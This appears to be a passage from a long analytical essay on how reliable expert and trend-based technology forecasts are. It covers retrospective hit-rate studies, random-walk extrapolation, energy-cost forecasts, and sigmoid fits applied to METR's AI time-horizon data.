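Kryder and Kim used the recent trend in disk density as a baseline; forecasting it wasn't their aim. Experts probably miss many stalls this way, because they assume the trend will continue and nobody asks them to put a probability on it. Kryder and Kim's main conclusion held up rather better, since they expected solid-state memory to struggle to match disks on cost per terabyte, and disks were still cheaper in 2020. But they reasoned partly that the ITRS lithography roadmap limited how densely rivals could pack their cells, and flash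 makers got around that limit by stacking cells in layers.

### What case histories cannot show

We can learn very little about how often experts are wrong by counting these cases, because people remember forecasts for being spectacularly wrong or surprisingly right. Writers still quote the 30 GHz desktop because it sounds absurd, and Hubbert is famous because his forecast for 1970 was right. People also remember how badly experts overestimated the cost of solar power. Suppose that 30% of limit forecasts fail, and that writers retell half of the failures but only a tenth of the successes. Out of 100 forecasts, readers will hear about 15 failures and 7 successes, and conclude that about two thirds of such forecasts fail.

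Even a complete collection would contain less evidence than it seems to. Hundreds of people forecast the end of optical lithography, but they read the same journals and used the same formula, and one invention could prove them all wrong together. Statisticians have a formula for this. If each pair of n forecasts has errors with correlation r, their average is only as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

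independent forecasts. Twenty forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2. The 800 contributors to the ITRS produced one clock-speed figure for each year, and when the stall came they were all wrong at once. Dependence also runs between technologies, as it did when Kryder and Kim relied on the lithography roadmap to judge the rivals of the hard disk.

Forecasts can also affect the outcome. Chipmakers planned their factories around the expected doubling, which helped bring it about. Henderson suspects that belief in the limits of optical lithography steered money towards X-rays, which could have made the forecast come true if the X-ray machines had worked. Estimating how often experts err therefore requires forecasts about many separate technologies, chosen without looking at the outcomes.

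## Retrospective studies that count right and wrong technology forecasts

Several researchers have tried to avoid the bias of famous examples by judging every entry in old lists of forecasts. Their hit rates (the share of forecasts that came true) range from 14% to 89% across studies. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, call the accuracy of expert forecasts very hard to assess. Much of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a hit.

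### Four sets of forecasts and two rules

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they considered "very likely" by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of eight judges rate them. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016) describes the method. Each judge rated each forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and the roughly 45 forecasts that averaged 2 or better passed. The business use of computers scored very well and human hibernation very badly. The scale combined whether a prediction had come true with how impressive it was, because a 1 was for a "truly remarkable" prediction that had come true and a 2 for a merely good one. The judges also differed greatly in how many of the innovations they thought had happened.

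In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018), two senior officials of the US Army Research Laboratory, assessed 81 forecasts from five sources of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a news magazine and a thriller. Most of the forecasts were for 2020. Ten senior Army scientists served as judges, and at least four assessed each forecast. A forecast counted as true if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered it for sale or put it into even experimental use. The judges could give partial credit. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti generally adopted the prevailing view, giving extra weight to the opinions of the most knowledgeable judges.

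The average score was 0.76. The hit rate was 81% if half-true forecasts count as hits and 73% if they don't. Kott and Perconti's highest figure, 89%, counts forecasts that pointed to research that had advanced and still attracted money, even if nobody had built the system. That figure may be useful to a research manager, but it doesn't measure whether the forecasts for 2020 came true.

The other two sets come from a consultancy, the Tauri Group, later renamed Bryce. Its analysts did the first study for the US Defense Department, checking published forecasts against later documents. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. Open Philanthropy then commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Its 16 source documents include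 *Limits to Growth* and the first report of the UN's climate panel. Both studies counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's time horizon on either side of the predicted date, so a ten-year forecast could miss by up to three years.

| Study | Forecasts judged | Rule for a hit | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100, from 1967 | Average rating of 2 or better | About 45% |
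| Fye and colleagues | About 300 | Within 30% of the horizon | 38–39% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 423, from 1964 to 2000 | Within 30% of the horizon, or within a range the forecaster gave | Better than an uninformed guess |
| Kott and Perconti | 81, from the 1990s | System exists by 2020 | 76% on average |

A single forecast can pass one rule and fail another. Suppose someone in 1995 predicted a technology for 2020 and it arrived in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a hit. Under the 30% rule, it would be a miss, because the technology had to arrive between mid-2012 and mid-2027.

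Even a perfectly informed forecaster would often fail the 30% rule. Say that an event has a constant hazard rate, and that she knows the rate exactly and names the median date, H years away. The probability that the event falls between 0.7H and 1.3H is

2^(−0.7) − 2^(−1.3) = 0.62 − 0.41 = 0.21

She scores a hit 21% of the time, and no other choice of date would take her above about 22%. Under a rule that accepts any arrival by the named date, her hit rate is 50%, and she can raise it to 75% by naming a date twice as far away. A hit rate of 14% is therefore less damning than it sounds, and one of 76% less impressive. (The 21% doesn't depend on H, so the fall from 38% to 14% at longer horizons needs some other explanation.)

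### Why a hit rate is not calibration

Most of these forecasts came without a probability, so counting how many came true doesn't show whether the forecasters were overconfident. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that if half of a forecaster's predictions come true, he has done well if he gave them 50% and badly if he gave them 90%.

| | Hit rate | Stated probability | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
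|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cora** | 60% | 60% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| **Dan** | 60% | 95% | 0.36 | 1.23 |

A study that counts hits would rank Cora and Dan equal, even though Cora is calibrated and Dan is badly overconfident. If Dan had reported 50% every time, his Brier score would have been 0.25, which is better than the score he got. A client who acts only on probabilities above 80% would ignore all of Cora's forecasts, act on all of Dan's, and be wrong forty times.

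Forecasters can also raise a hit rate by choosing easy questions. If Cora added a hundred near-certainties, such as that world population will still exceed five billion in ten years, her hit rate would go from 60% to 80% without her knowing anything more about technology. Muehlhauser therefore wants to compare hit rates with a baseline, the forecasts that a simple poll or an extended trend line would have given for the same questions at the time. None of the studies has a satisfactory one. Mullins found that every forecasting method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser isn't convinced by the model of random guessing in that study or in the one by Fye and colleagues.

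Kahn and Wiener came close to stating a probability when they wrote that they "would probably agree" with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser points to a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they described as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". That implies probabilities between one in six and five in six, so they must have put the first hundred above 83%. This is evidence against reading the 90 to 95% loosely, even though they also denied that their book was an attempt to predict. If they gave each of the hundred a 90% chance and 45 came true, their average Brier score was 0.45, much worse than if they had said 50% throughout.

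Kott and Perconti discarded the little information about uncertainty that their sources contained. Where a source wrote that a technology might be available by 2020 if research went well, they changed this to a statement that it would be. One forecaster, Michael O'Hanlon, had discussed his uncertainty at length. As a result, when a forecast failed, a forecaster who meant a 30% chance got the same mark as one who was certain.

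### Horizon, field and method

Longer-term forecasts were less accurate in the study by Fye and colleagues, where horizon and method were the only two of nine attributes with a statistically significant effect. Carie Mullins's larger 2012 extension again found short-term forecasts more accurate than medium- and long-term ones, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Her 2018 study found no difference in accuracy between horizons of ten years, 11 to 20 years and more than 20. These findings are compatible because the 2018 study included no horizons shorter than ten years, so it couldn't detect an earlier drop in accuracy.

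The psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts for probabilities, mostly about politics and economics. Open Philanthropy gives the experts' calibration scores as 0.023 for forecasts one or two years ahead and 0.026 for longer ones, usually three to five years. These scores correspond to average gaps of about 15 and 16 percentage points between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Calibration was mediocre but hardly any worse for the longer forecasts, although few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when the scores were calculated.

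The difference between fields is more consistent across studies. About 80% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with less than about half in the other fields. In Kott and Perconti's set, forecasts about technologies for gathering, processing or disrupting information scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest, but couldn't explain why from their data.

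Albright suggests that computing was already steadily improving and getting cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could build on those trends. That seems plausible, but it means their good record depended on the trends lasting. If the number of transistors on a chip had stopped growing in 1975, the same reasoning would have led them to be wrong about most of computing. Their success is evidence that extending a strong trend can work for decades, but not that they could have recognised its end. Even in this favourable field, engineers wrongly expected 10 GHz processors.

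Fye and colleagues found that expert judgment was best for predicting whether an event would happen, and quantitative methods were best for predicting when. The 2018 study found that trend analysis, with or without numbers, was more accurate than expert opinion. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to ask experts when a trend will stall. But nobody assigned forecasters to methods at random. Analysts can draw a trend line only where records exist, and well-measured quantities may be easier to forecast. Muehlhauser raises this as a general weakness of such studies.

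He also doubts that the forecasters were trying very hard to be accurate, since in most cases nobody had a concrete plan to check their forecasts. Many of the forecasts are too vague to check. For example, a 1964 forecast of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000 could mean a universal vaccine or just wide use of several ordinary ones. Others, such as a forecast that 400 cities would pass a million people, are precise, but there is no good data to check them against.

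The analysts had to leave out the forecasts they could not verify. In 2012 they could verify only 1,055 of 2,092 assessable forecasts, and in 2018 only 435 of 761. If half the forecasts are left out and 40% of the rest are right, the overall hit rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%.

Even fewer AI forecasts can be scored. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions, going back to 1950, of when machines would match human intelligence. No such machine existed, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong and the rest could not yet be judged. They looked for patterns in the dates instead. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts gave similar dates, and the predictions still open looked much like those that had already failed. These patterns are a good reason to doubt that the experts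 had special knowledge of the date, but they don't show how often experts are right or that the open predictions were wrong. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues still list a lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main problems, although some shorter-range AI forecasts have come due.

### Forecasts that something will not happen

None of these studies gives a separate hit rate for limit forecasts. The closest evidence comes from an older study, *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976), which compared American predictions with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and predictions that the status quo would continue were not significantly more or less accurate than predictions of change. But predicting the status quo is different from forecasting a limit. Someone who said in 1910 that shops would go on delivering by horse was predicting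 the status quo without forecasting a limit, while a forecast that aircraft would keep getting faster was a prediction of change.

Kott and Perconti's list includes at least five forecasts of what would *not* exist by 2020, all from O'Hanlon's book. Two of them, on laser weapons and electromagnetic guns, contradict other entries, so the list could not have scored 100%. The scoring rule was also much harsher on these five, because one tested prototype anywhere in the world would refute them but confirm a positive forecast. At least one of the five, that networks would lack the capacity to distribute imagery on the battlefield, looks like a false alarm, because soldiers were watching live video from drones well before 2020.

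The 2018 study, by contrast, includes negative forecasts, such as the correct one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, but does not score them properly. According to Open Philanthropy, the analysts treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would first happen, and gave many negative ones a timing error of zero. They also marked a 1975 forecast about NASA's antennas in 1985 as wrong by 13 years because the antennas were already in place in 1972. Mullins attached spreadsheets of all the forecasts and judgements, so someone could still find and rescore the negative ones.

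Forecasts that a new capability will arrive provide some evidence about stalls. Each is roughly a bet that progress will continue, so a failed forecast resembles a missed stall. Kahn and Wiener gave more than an 83% chance to innovations of which only 45% arrived, which suggests that forecasters can badly overestimate progress outside computing. The comparison is loose, since a technology may also fail to appear because nobody wants it. The studies contain almost nothing about false alarms because they start from what forecasters said would happen. Kott and Perconti acknowledge that they did not count the technologies that arrived but that nobody on their list had predicted.

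Both Fye and colleagues and Mullins found that forecasters were as likely to name a date too early as too late. This doesn't show that forecasters were unbiased, because the error in years can be measured only for events that happened. The comparison leaves out predicted events that never happened, and in all of those cases the forecaster expected progress too soon.

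## Experts against simple trend extrapolation

Anyone can extend a trend line without knowing how the technology works, so experts are worth asking only if they forecast better than the line does. The studies that counted hits and misses had no good way to check this. Farmer and Lafond developed one, which turns a record of past growth into probabilities for future growth. These can be scored by the same rules as an expert's probabilities.

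### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond work with the logarithm of a technology's cost, because a steady percentage fall then becomes a straight line. In their model,

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change. The noise is a random shock with standard deviation K, called the volatility. A measure of performance fits the same model with a positive drift.

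Forecasters more often fit a straight line to the data, which assumes that costs return to the line after a bad year. In a random walk, each year starts from wherever the previous one ended. Shocks therefore accumulate, and uncertainty keeps growing with the forecast horizon even if the forecaster knows the drift exactly.

The forecast for τ years ahead is the latest value plus τ times the average of the last m yearly changes. It can miss for two reasons. New shocks over the τ years have a total variance of K²τ. The estimated drift is also off, by an amount with variance K²/m, and the forecast repeats that mistake every year, which adds K²τ²/m. Together:

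variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Error in the estimated growth rate and future random shocks contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back. At longer horizons, the growth-rate error contributes more. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same m changes, so the probabilities come from Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which makes large errors more likely than a normal distribution does.

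### Hindcasts for 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, mostly from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. These included transistors, solar panels and beer. For each past year, they fitted the model to the previous five yearly changes and forecast every later year for which they had data. This produced 6,391 hindcasts at horizons of up to 20 years. Five changes is very little data, but many series had only 15 or 20 points, so a longer window would have left fewer forecasts to test.

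The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. Years of unusually fast progress tended to follow one another, and so did slow years. Shocks that persist add up to more than independent ones. Farmer and Lafond therefore let a fraction θ of each year's shock carry over into the next. For long records and horizons, this multiplies the variance by about

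(1 + θ)² / (1 + θ²)

With θ at 0.63, the factor is 1.9, and the stated uncertainty then matched the actual errors well at nearly every horizon from one to 20 years.

The match is less impressive because they chose 0.63 to produce it. When they estimated the carry-over from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which their tests rejected as too small to explain the errors. The higher value may also compensate for breaks in trends, which the model otherwise leaves out. Still, a single value fitted the errors at 20 different horizons, which was not guaranteed.

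When forecasts looked more than 11 years ahead, progress tended to be slower than predicted. Few of the series are long enough to test this, but it is the bias one would expect if some trends slow down.

Many analysts prefer experience curves to trends over time, because time alone does not make anything cheaper. In an experience curve, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six cost-forecasting formulas on 62 technologies and ranked the experience curve first. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) repeated the test on 51 technologies, using the random-walk approach. Even with the actual figures for future production, which no real forecaster would have, the experience curve did only slightly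 better than the plain trend over time.

Cumulative production usually grows at a steady exponential rate, so an experience curve, which relates cost to cumulative production, is almost the same as a trend over time. The growth is steady because a running total smooths out good and bad years. If production grows by about 10% a year, the variance in the total's growth is only a twentieth of the variance in production's growth. For solar panels, the logarithm of cost fell by 0.121 a year while the logarithm of cumulative production rose by 0.318. The ratio of 0.38 implies that cost fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production (1 − 2^(−0.38)).

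If the growth rate of production halved, the experience curve would predict costs falling half as fast, while the time trend would predict the same rate of decline as before. Lafond and colleagues cannot tell which forecast would be right, because they have shown correlation between production and cost, not causation. AI has the same problem, since computing power and capability have both grown exponentially. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that capability growth would slow along with growth in computing power.

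### How often a trend slows by chance

Suppose that a measure of performance has grown by 0.40 a year in natural logarithms (49% a year) over ten yearly changes, with a volatility of 0.20. The forecast for the next five years is growth of 2.0, or 7.4-fold. Its standard error is

0.20 × √(5 + 25/10) = 0.548

Growth at half the trend would be 1.0 in natural log units, or 2.7-fold. That is 1.0 / 0.548 = 1.83 standard errors below the forecast, and with nine degrees of freedom the probability of growth that low or lower is about 5%. If shocks carry over with θ = 0.63, the standard error rises to 0.71 and the probability to about 10%.

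| Growth below half the trend over | Independent shocks | Shocks that carry over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18% | 18% |
| 5 years | 5% | 10% |
| 10 years | 3% | 6% |

If a forecasting question defines a slowdown as twelve months of growth below half the earlier rate, a trend like this one will meet that definition in about one year out of five or six, even if nothing is wrong with the technology.

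A volatility of 0.20 is also low for a trend this fast. Farmer and Lafond found that rapidly improving technologies improve less steadily. A straight line fitted to their data gives a volatility of about 0.32 for a drift of 0.40. Using 0.32 instead of 0.20 raises the five-year probability from 5% to 14% with independent shocks, and from 10% to 20% with carry-over.

All these figures describe ordinary variation in a process that stays the same, along with the forecaster's uncertainty about its drift and volatility. They do not cover a break in the process itself, such as the one that stopped clock speeds. That probability has to come from somewhere else. Someone who sees a 15% chance of a break that would drag five-year growth below half the trend, and a 10% chance of the same result without a break, should forecast 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10, or about 24%. (This may count some breaks twice, if the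 carry-over already makes up for them.)

### Forecasts of energy costs

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts directly with extrapolation. It took experts' earlier ranges for the future costs of six energy technologies, generated forecasts from various past years with models based on time or cumulative production, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. The ranges ran from the 5th to the 95th percentile, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs*, and the models' median forecasts were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. Both experts and models underestimated progress in almost every case.

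The experts could have fixed their coverage by widening their ranges. Such overconfidence is common. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that retrospective reviews often find actual values outside experts' ranges. The experts' less accurate medians are a more serious problem, because wider ranges wouldn't correct them. But costs fell unusually fast in this period, which favoured whichever method was more optimistic. In a decade of disappointing progress, the experts' more cautious forecasts might have been more accurate.

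Six technologies is also a small sample. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the research team's caution that the technologies are correlated and were studied over one particular period. If the forecast errors had a correlation of 0.5 across technologies, the six would count as only about 1.7 independent tests.

**Wind.** *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (Wiser, Jenni and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2015 survey of 163 wind experts. Their median forecasts were for the cost of wind electricity to fall by 24 to 30% by 2030 and 35 to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind farm (Berkeley Lab, *Experts anticipate significant continued reductions in wind energy costs*, 2016). *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) checked these forecasts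 five years later. Between 2014 and 2019, onshore costs had fallen by 28 to 36% and offshore costs by 28 to 49%, at least as much as the experts had expected by 2030.

The experts had also given a low-cost estimate, which they thought costs had only a 10% chance of falling below. Costs fell well below the median expert's low-cost estimate. A single miss at 10% does not prove that the experts were overconfident, particularly as they all faced the same surprises. Borrowing became cheaper, governments began to award contracts by auction, and turbines grew faster than expected. Wiser and colleagues had told the experts to ignore interest rates and the price of materials, but adjusting for these removes only a small part of the forecast error.

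Extrapolation would not have predicted onshore wind costs any better than the experts did. Over the long run, those costs had fallen by 10 to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and the experts' median forecast was consistent with that. Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 35 to 46% per doubling. For offshore wind, extrapolation would have done worse than the experts, because costs had risen from 2000 to 2014 and the trend implied further increases. Although the data did not yet show a reversal, the experts correctly expected one, but they badly underestimated how fast costs would then fall.

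Wiser and colleagues surveyed 140 experts in 2020, who expected roughly the same percentage falls in cost as in the first survey. Because they started from a much lower cost, their forecasts for 2050 were about half as high as the first survey's. Their onshore forecasts imply a fall of about 13% per doubling, which is close to the long-run rate and far below the recent one. In effect, they accepted the new level of costs and kept the old rate of decline, as a random walk model fitted to a long record would.

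**Solar.** Forecasters have often assumed that the cost of solar panels or solar electricity could not fall below some floor. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2021) found that costs repeatedly fell below these floors and that extrapolating the trend had produced better forecasts.

Farmer and Lafond published their own forecast of solar panel prices. Panels cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year. Their formula gives a median of 27 cents for 2024, in 2013 dollars, with a 95% range from about 6 cents to $1.24. Panels sold for roughly 10 cents in 2024. That was within the range, but the median was more than twice the actual price, and the range was too wide to be much help to someone deciding whether to build a factory.

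Extrapolating the spread of solar power went wrong in the other direction. Farmer and Lafond compared an optimistic International Energy Agency scenario, in which solar panels generate 16% of the world's electricity in 2050, with a simple trend line in which solar power supplies 20% of all energy by 2027. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, so the trend line was far too high, while the agency's figure now looks cautious. However, Farmer and Lafond had tested their method on costs, not on how widely people use a technology.

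Expert forecasts of energy costs have also been too optimistic at times. Farmer and Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of the cost of nuclear power in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades. Those experts kept expecting progress that did not come, so their error was closer to missing a stall than to predicting one that never happened.

### The case for asking experts anyway

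Experts can know about a constraint before it slows a trend, but an extrapolation, however refined, can't reflect that constraint until it shows up in the data. Chip designers knew about leakage before clock speeds stalled, but no statistical analysis of past speeds could have revealed it. Experts may also know that a mine is running out, that a law takes effect next year, or that nobody has started building a needed factory.

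It is hard to tell such constraints from those that engineers or suppliers will get around. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir argued in Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper* that falling prices might still reach a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon, the raw material for most panels, became expensive. Prices later fell to new lows. Gambhir also suggested that experts tend to be cautious because anyone who forecasts an 80% price drop within ten years risks ridicule, even though solar prices have already fallen that fast. If he is right, some experts forecast a limit because it sounds respectable, not because of what they know.

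Experts may be more useful if analysts ask them about the technology instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 method by Sievert and colleagues, who had experts rate how complex a technology's parts are and how much each installation needs customising. They used the records of other technologies to convert these ratings into rates of cost decline. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the projected ranges overlapped with 83 to 100% of actual costs. This test was lenient, because a wide enough range will overlap with almost anything and the researchers ran it after the outcomes were known. But the method makes sense, because it asks experts about things they can observe and takes the rate of cost decline from past data.

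### Trends that survived long enough to study

Trends usually get into a database because somebody noticed them. Lafond and colleagues took most of their data from published studies of experience curves and acknowledge that the sample is probably strongly biased. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of their 66 technologies, including nuclear power, whose costs had risen two- or threefold, because costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record. A forecaster in 1960 could not have made that selection, because she would not have known that solar power would get cheaper and nuclear power would not. The rule could also exclude a technology that improved for ten years and then got worse, and forecasters of stalls need such cases.

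The data also miss breaks because many of the records end early. Nearly three quarters of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals or metals, and many of those records stop in 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book they come from. Many of these chemicals are made from oil, which roughly quadrupled in price in 1973 and 1974. The hindcasts on the records that stop in 1972 were therefore not tested on what happened after that rise.

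Both effects make trends look more durable than they are, so a slowdown is probably more likely than the formula implies. Estimating how much more likely would require a list of technologies chosen early and then tracked whether or not they improved.

### What a short AI record allows

METR's time-horizon record starts in 2019, so it contains about seven yearly changes, and the faster growth since 2024 covers only about two. The table shows how much the length of a record affects a five-year forecast, using the earlier example's drift of 0.40, volatility of 0.20 and independent shocks.

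| Yearly changes in the record | 95% range for five-year growth | Chance of growth below half the trend |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.9-fold to 62-fold | 12% |
| 10 | 2.1-fold to 26-fold | 5% |
| 30 | 2.8-fold to 20-fold | 2% |

With four yearly changes, the range runs from a small decline to a 62-fold increase. The expected squared error is finite only with at least four changes, so yearly data can't be used for the trend since 2024, which is too short.

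In a random walk, the estimated growth rate, or drift, depends only on the first and last values and the time between them. Testing more AI systems each year would therefore improve the estimate of volatility, but learning much more about the growth rate requires waiting for more years of data.

Measurement errors also distort a forecast more when the record is short. Suppose METR lowers its latest time horizon by 20%, about the largest correction it made in March 2026, and leaves the first unchanged. This lowers both the forecast's starting point and the estimated growth rate. It cuts the five-year forecast by 54% if the record covers two years, but by 28% if it covers ten.

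A trend forecast can depend heavily on how many years of data it uses. A time horizon that doubles every four months, the recent rate, grows 64-fold in two years. At the older rate of seven months, it grows 11-fold. Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts kept improving as they lengthened the record to 16 years, which favours the older, slower rate. But that result depends on growth rates staying mostly constant, and if something has permanently sped up AI progress, the early years are misleading. Their database contains no measure of AI capability that could show whether this has happened. Forecasts can also differ when the rate is agreed. *The structure of technological learning* found that defensible versions of the experience curve gave materially different forecasts for hydrogen equipment at the same learning rate.

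The seven-month doubling time, seven yearly changes and a volatility of about 0.9 still give a rough baseline. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line gives that volatility if it extends to a trend this fast. With these inputs, there is about a one-in-four chance that the time horizon will grow at less than half the trend rate over the next two years, doubling more slowly than every 14 months. If the volatility is half as large, the chance is about one in ten. An expert who gives a much higher or lower probability should be able to name the constraint, or the source of faster progress, that justifies the difference.

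## Why curve fitting rarely finds the ceiling in advance

A random walk with drift has no ceiling, so forecasters who expect a trend to level off often fit a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, instead. A sigmoid starts out almost exponential, then bends and flattens towards a maximum. The fitted curve usually matches past data very well, but its maximum is unreliable because it depends on a part of the curve that early data don't cover. Forecasters therefore still need to ask experts where a trend will stop.

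### Growth rate, ceiling and inflection point

The most common sigmoid is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

y' = k(1 − y/L)y

y is the quantity, y' is the amount it gains per unit of time, k is the initial growth rate and L is the ceiling. The damping term, in brackets, is close to 1 when y is far below L, so the quantity grows exponentially at rate k. The term falls to zero as y approaches L.

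The yearly gain is largest at the inflection point, where y reaches L/2. The percentage growth rate, k(1 − y/L), falls throughout and is half of k at that point. So if a slowdown means growth below half the earlier rate, a logistic trend enters one at its inflection point.

Long before that, the damping is very hard to see. A quantity that initially doubles every 7 months will double every 7.1 months when it reaches 1% of its ceiling, and every 7.8 months at 10%. Three perfect measurements would still be enough to find the ceiling, because the curve has only three unknowns (k, L and the date of the inflection). For measurements at equal intervals, with u standing for 1/y, the solution is

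1/L = (u₁u₃ − u₂²) / (u₁ + u₃ − 2u₂)

Fitting a logistic curve to three equally spaced measurements of 10, 19.80 and 38.83 gives a ceiling of about 1,000. If the last value is measured 2% too low, the estimated ceiling falls to about 330. If it is measured 2% too high, the fit gives no ceiling, because the percentage growth rate appears to be rising.

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why this problem is so general. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate k and almost none about the ceiling L, and after the inflection point the reverse is true. Adding more early data helps surprisingly little. John D. Cook's *Trying to fit a logistic curve* describes a simulation with slightly noisy data and a true ceiling of 1. When the data stopped at the inflection point, the software found no answer, however many points Cook gave it. When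 the data ran until the curve had reached 88% of its ceiling, estimates of the ceiling still ranged from 0.83 to 1.70.

Cook assumed that the forecaster knows the curve is logistic. In practice the damping may follow some other rule, and Sandberg and colleagues give an example in which it stays switched off until halfway:

damping = the smaller of 1 and 2 − 2y/L

While y is below L/2, half its ceiling, the damping term is exactly 1, so growth is purely exponential. Sandberg and colleagues draw the curves for ceilings of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5, and any two are identical until the one with the lower ceiling reaches half of it. Even infinitely many perfect measurements from before that point could not distinguish them. Something similar can happen when a new product sells first to enthusiasts and only later to everyone else, because sales to enthusiasts may reveal nothing about how many other people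 will want it. Fitting a logistic curve anyway produces what Sandberg and colleagues call "spurious certainty", because the estimated ceiling comes from the assumption that damping grows in proportion to y.

Early logistic fits also tend to predict a slowdown too soon and a ceiling too low. Sandberg and colleagues simulated an epidemic and refitted a logistic curve as the cases came in. Until the real inflection point, the fitted one stayed close to the date of the forecast. Early estimates of the ceiling tend towards twice the current level. Someone who refits the curve every year will therefore keep predicting that growth is about to slow, much as peak-oil forecasters did. Researchers who fitted a logistic model to Covid-19 in July 2020 expected about 14 million infections in total, but by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times as high.

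### A sigmoid for METR's time horizons

METR mentioned a sigmoid fit in its original paper on time horizons, but said that the inflection point lay far in the future. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disagreed. They fitted a logistic curve to the 50% time horizons of the 15 models that METR had labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint.

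They also built a two-part model, because they suspected that two technologies lay behind the trend:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

"Base" is the ability an AI model has without step-by-step reasoning, and "reasoning" is what it gains from training to work through problems in steps, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024. Each is fitted with its own sigmoid over time, with an inflection point on 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The resulting projections stay close to METR's exponential until early July 2026 and then flatten.

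Ge and colleagues report the mean squared error of each curve. The square root gives the size of a typical miss in minutes.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model with sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model with flexible curves (splines) | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model with exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

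The single sigmoid has by far the lowest error, but these errors measure how well each curve matches the data that Ge and colleagues used to fit it. An exponential is nearly the same as a logistic curve with an enormous ceiling, so when both are fitted by minimising the same error, the best logistic curve can never fit much worse than the best exponential, even if the trend is truly exponential.

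The exponential and the single sigmoid were fitted to minimise different errors. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the horizon, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for an old model and a new one. The single sigmoid minimised squared error in minutes, the same measure used in the table. On that scale the older models hardly matter. GPT-4's horizon was about 5 minutes, and a curve that put it at zero would add only about 2 to the mean squared error. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that all their estimates are in-sample. They write that their goal is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are. The conference version, *Position*, makes the bolder claim in its title that AI capabilities are not increasing exponentially, but it keeps the disclaimer.

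The recent measurements, which matter most to the sigmoid, are also very noisy. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists the following values in minutes for the older set of tasks:

| Model | Released | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | 94 | 48 to 165 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 109 | 48 to 235 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 138 | 68 to 281 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | 173 | 81 to 411 |

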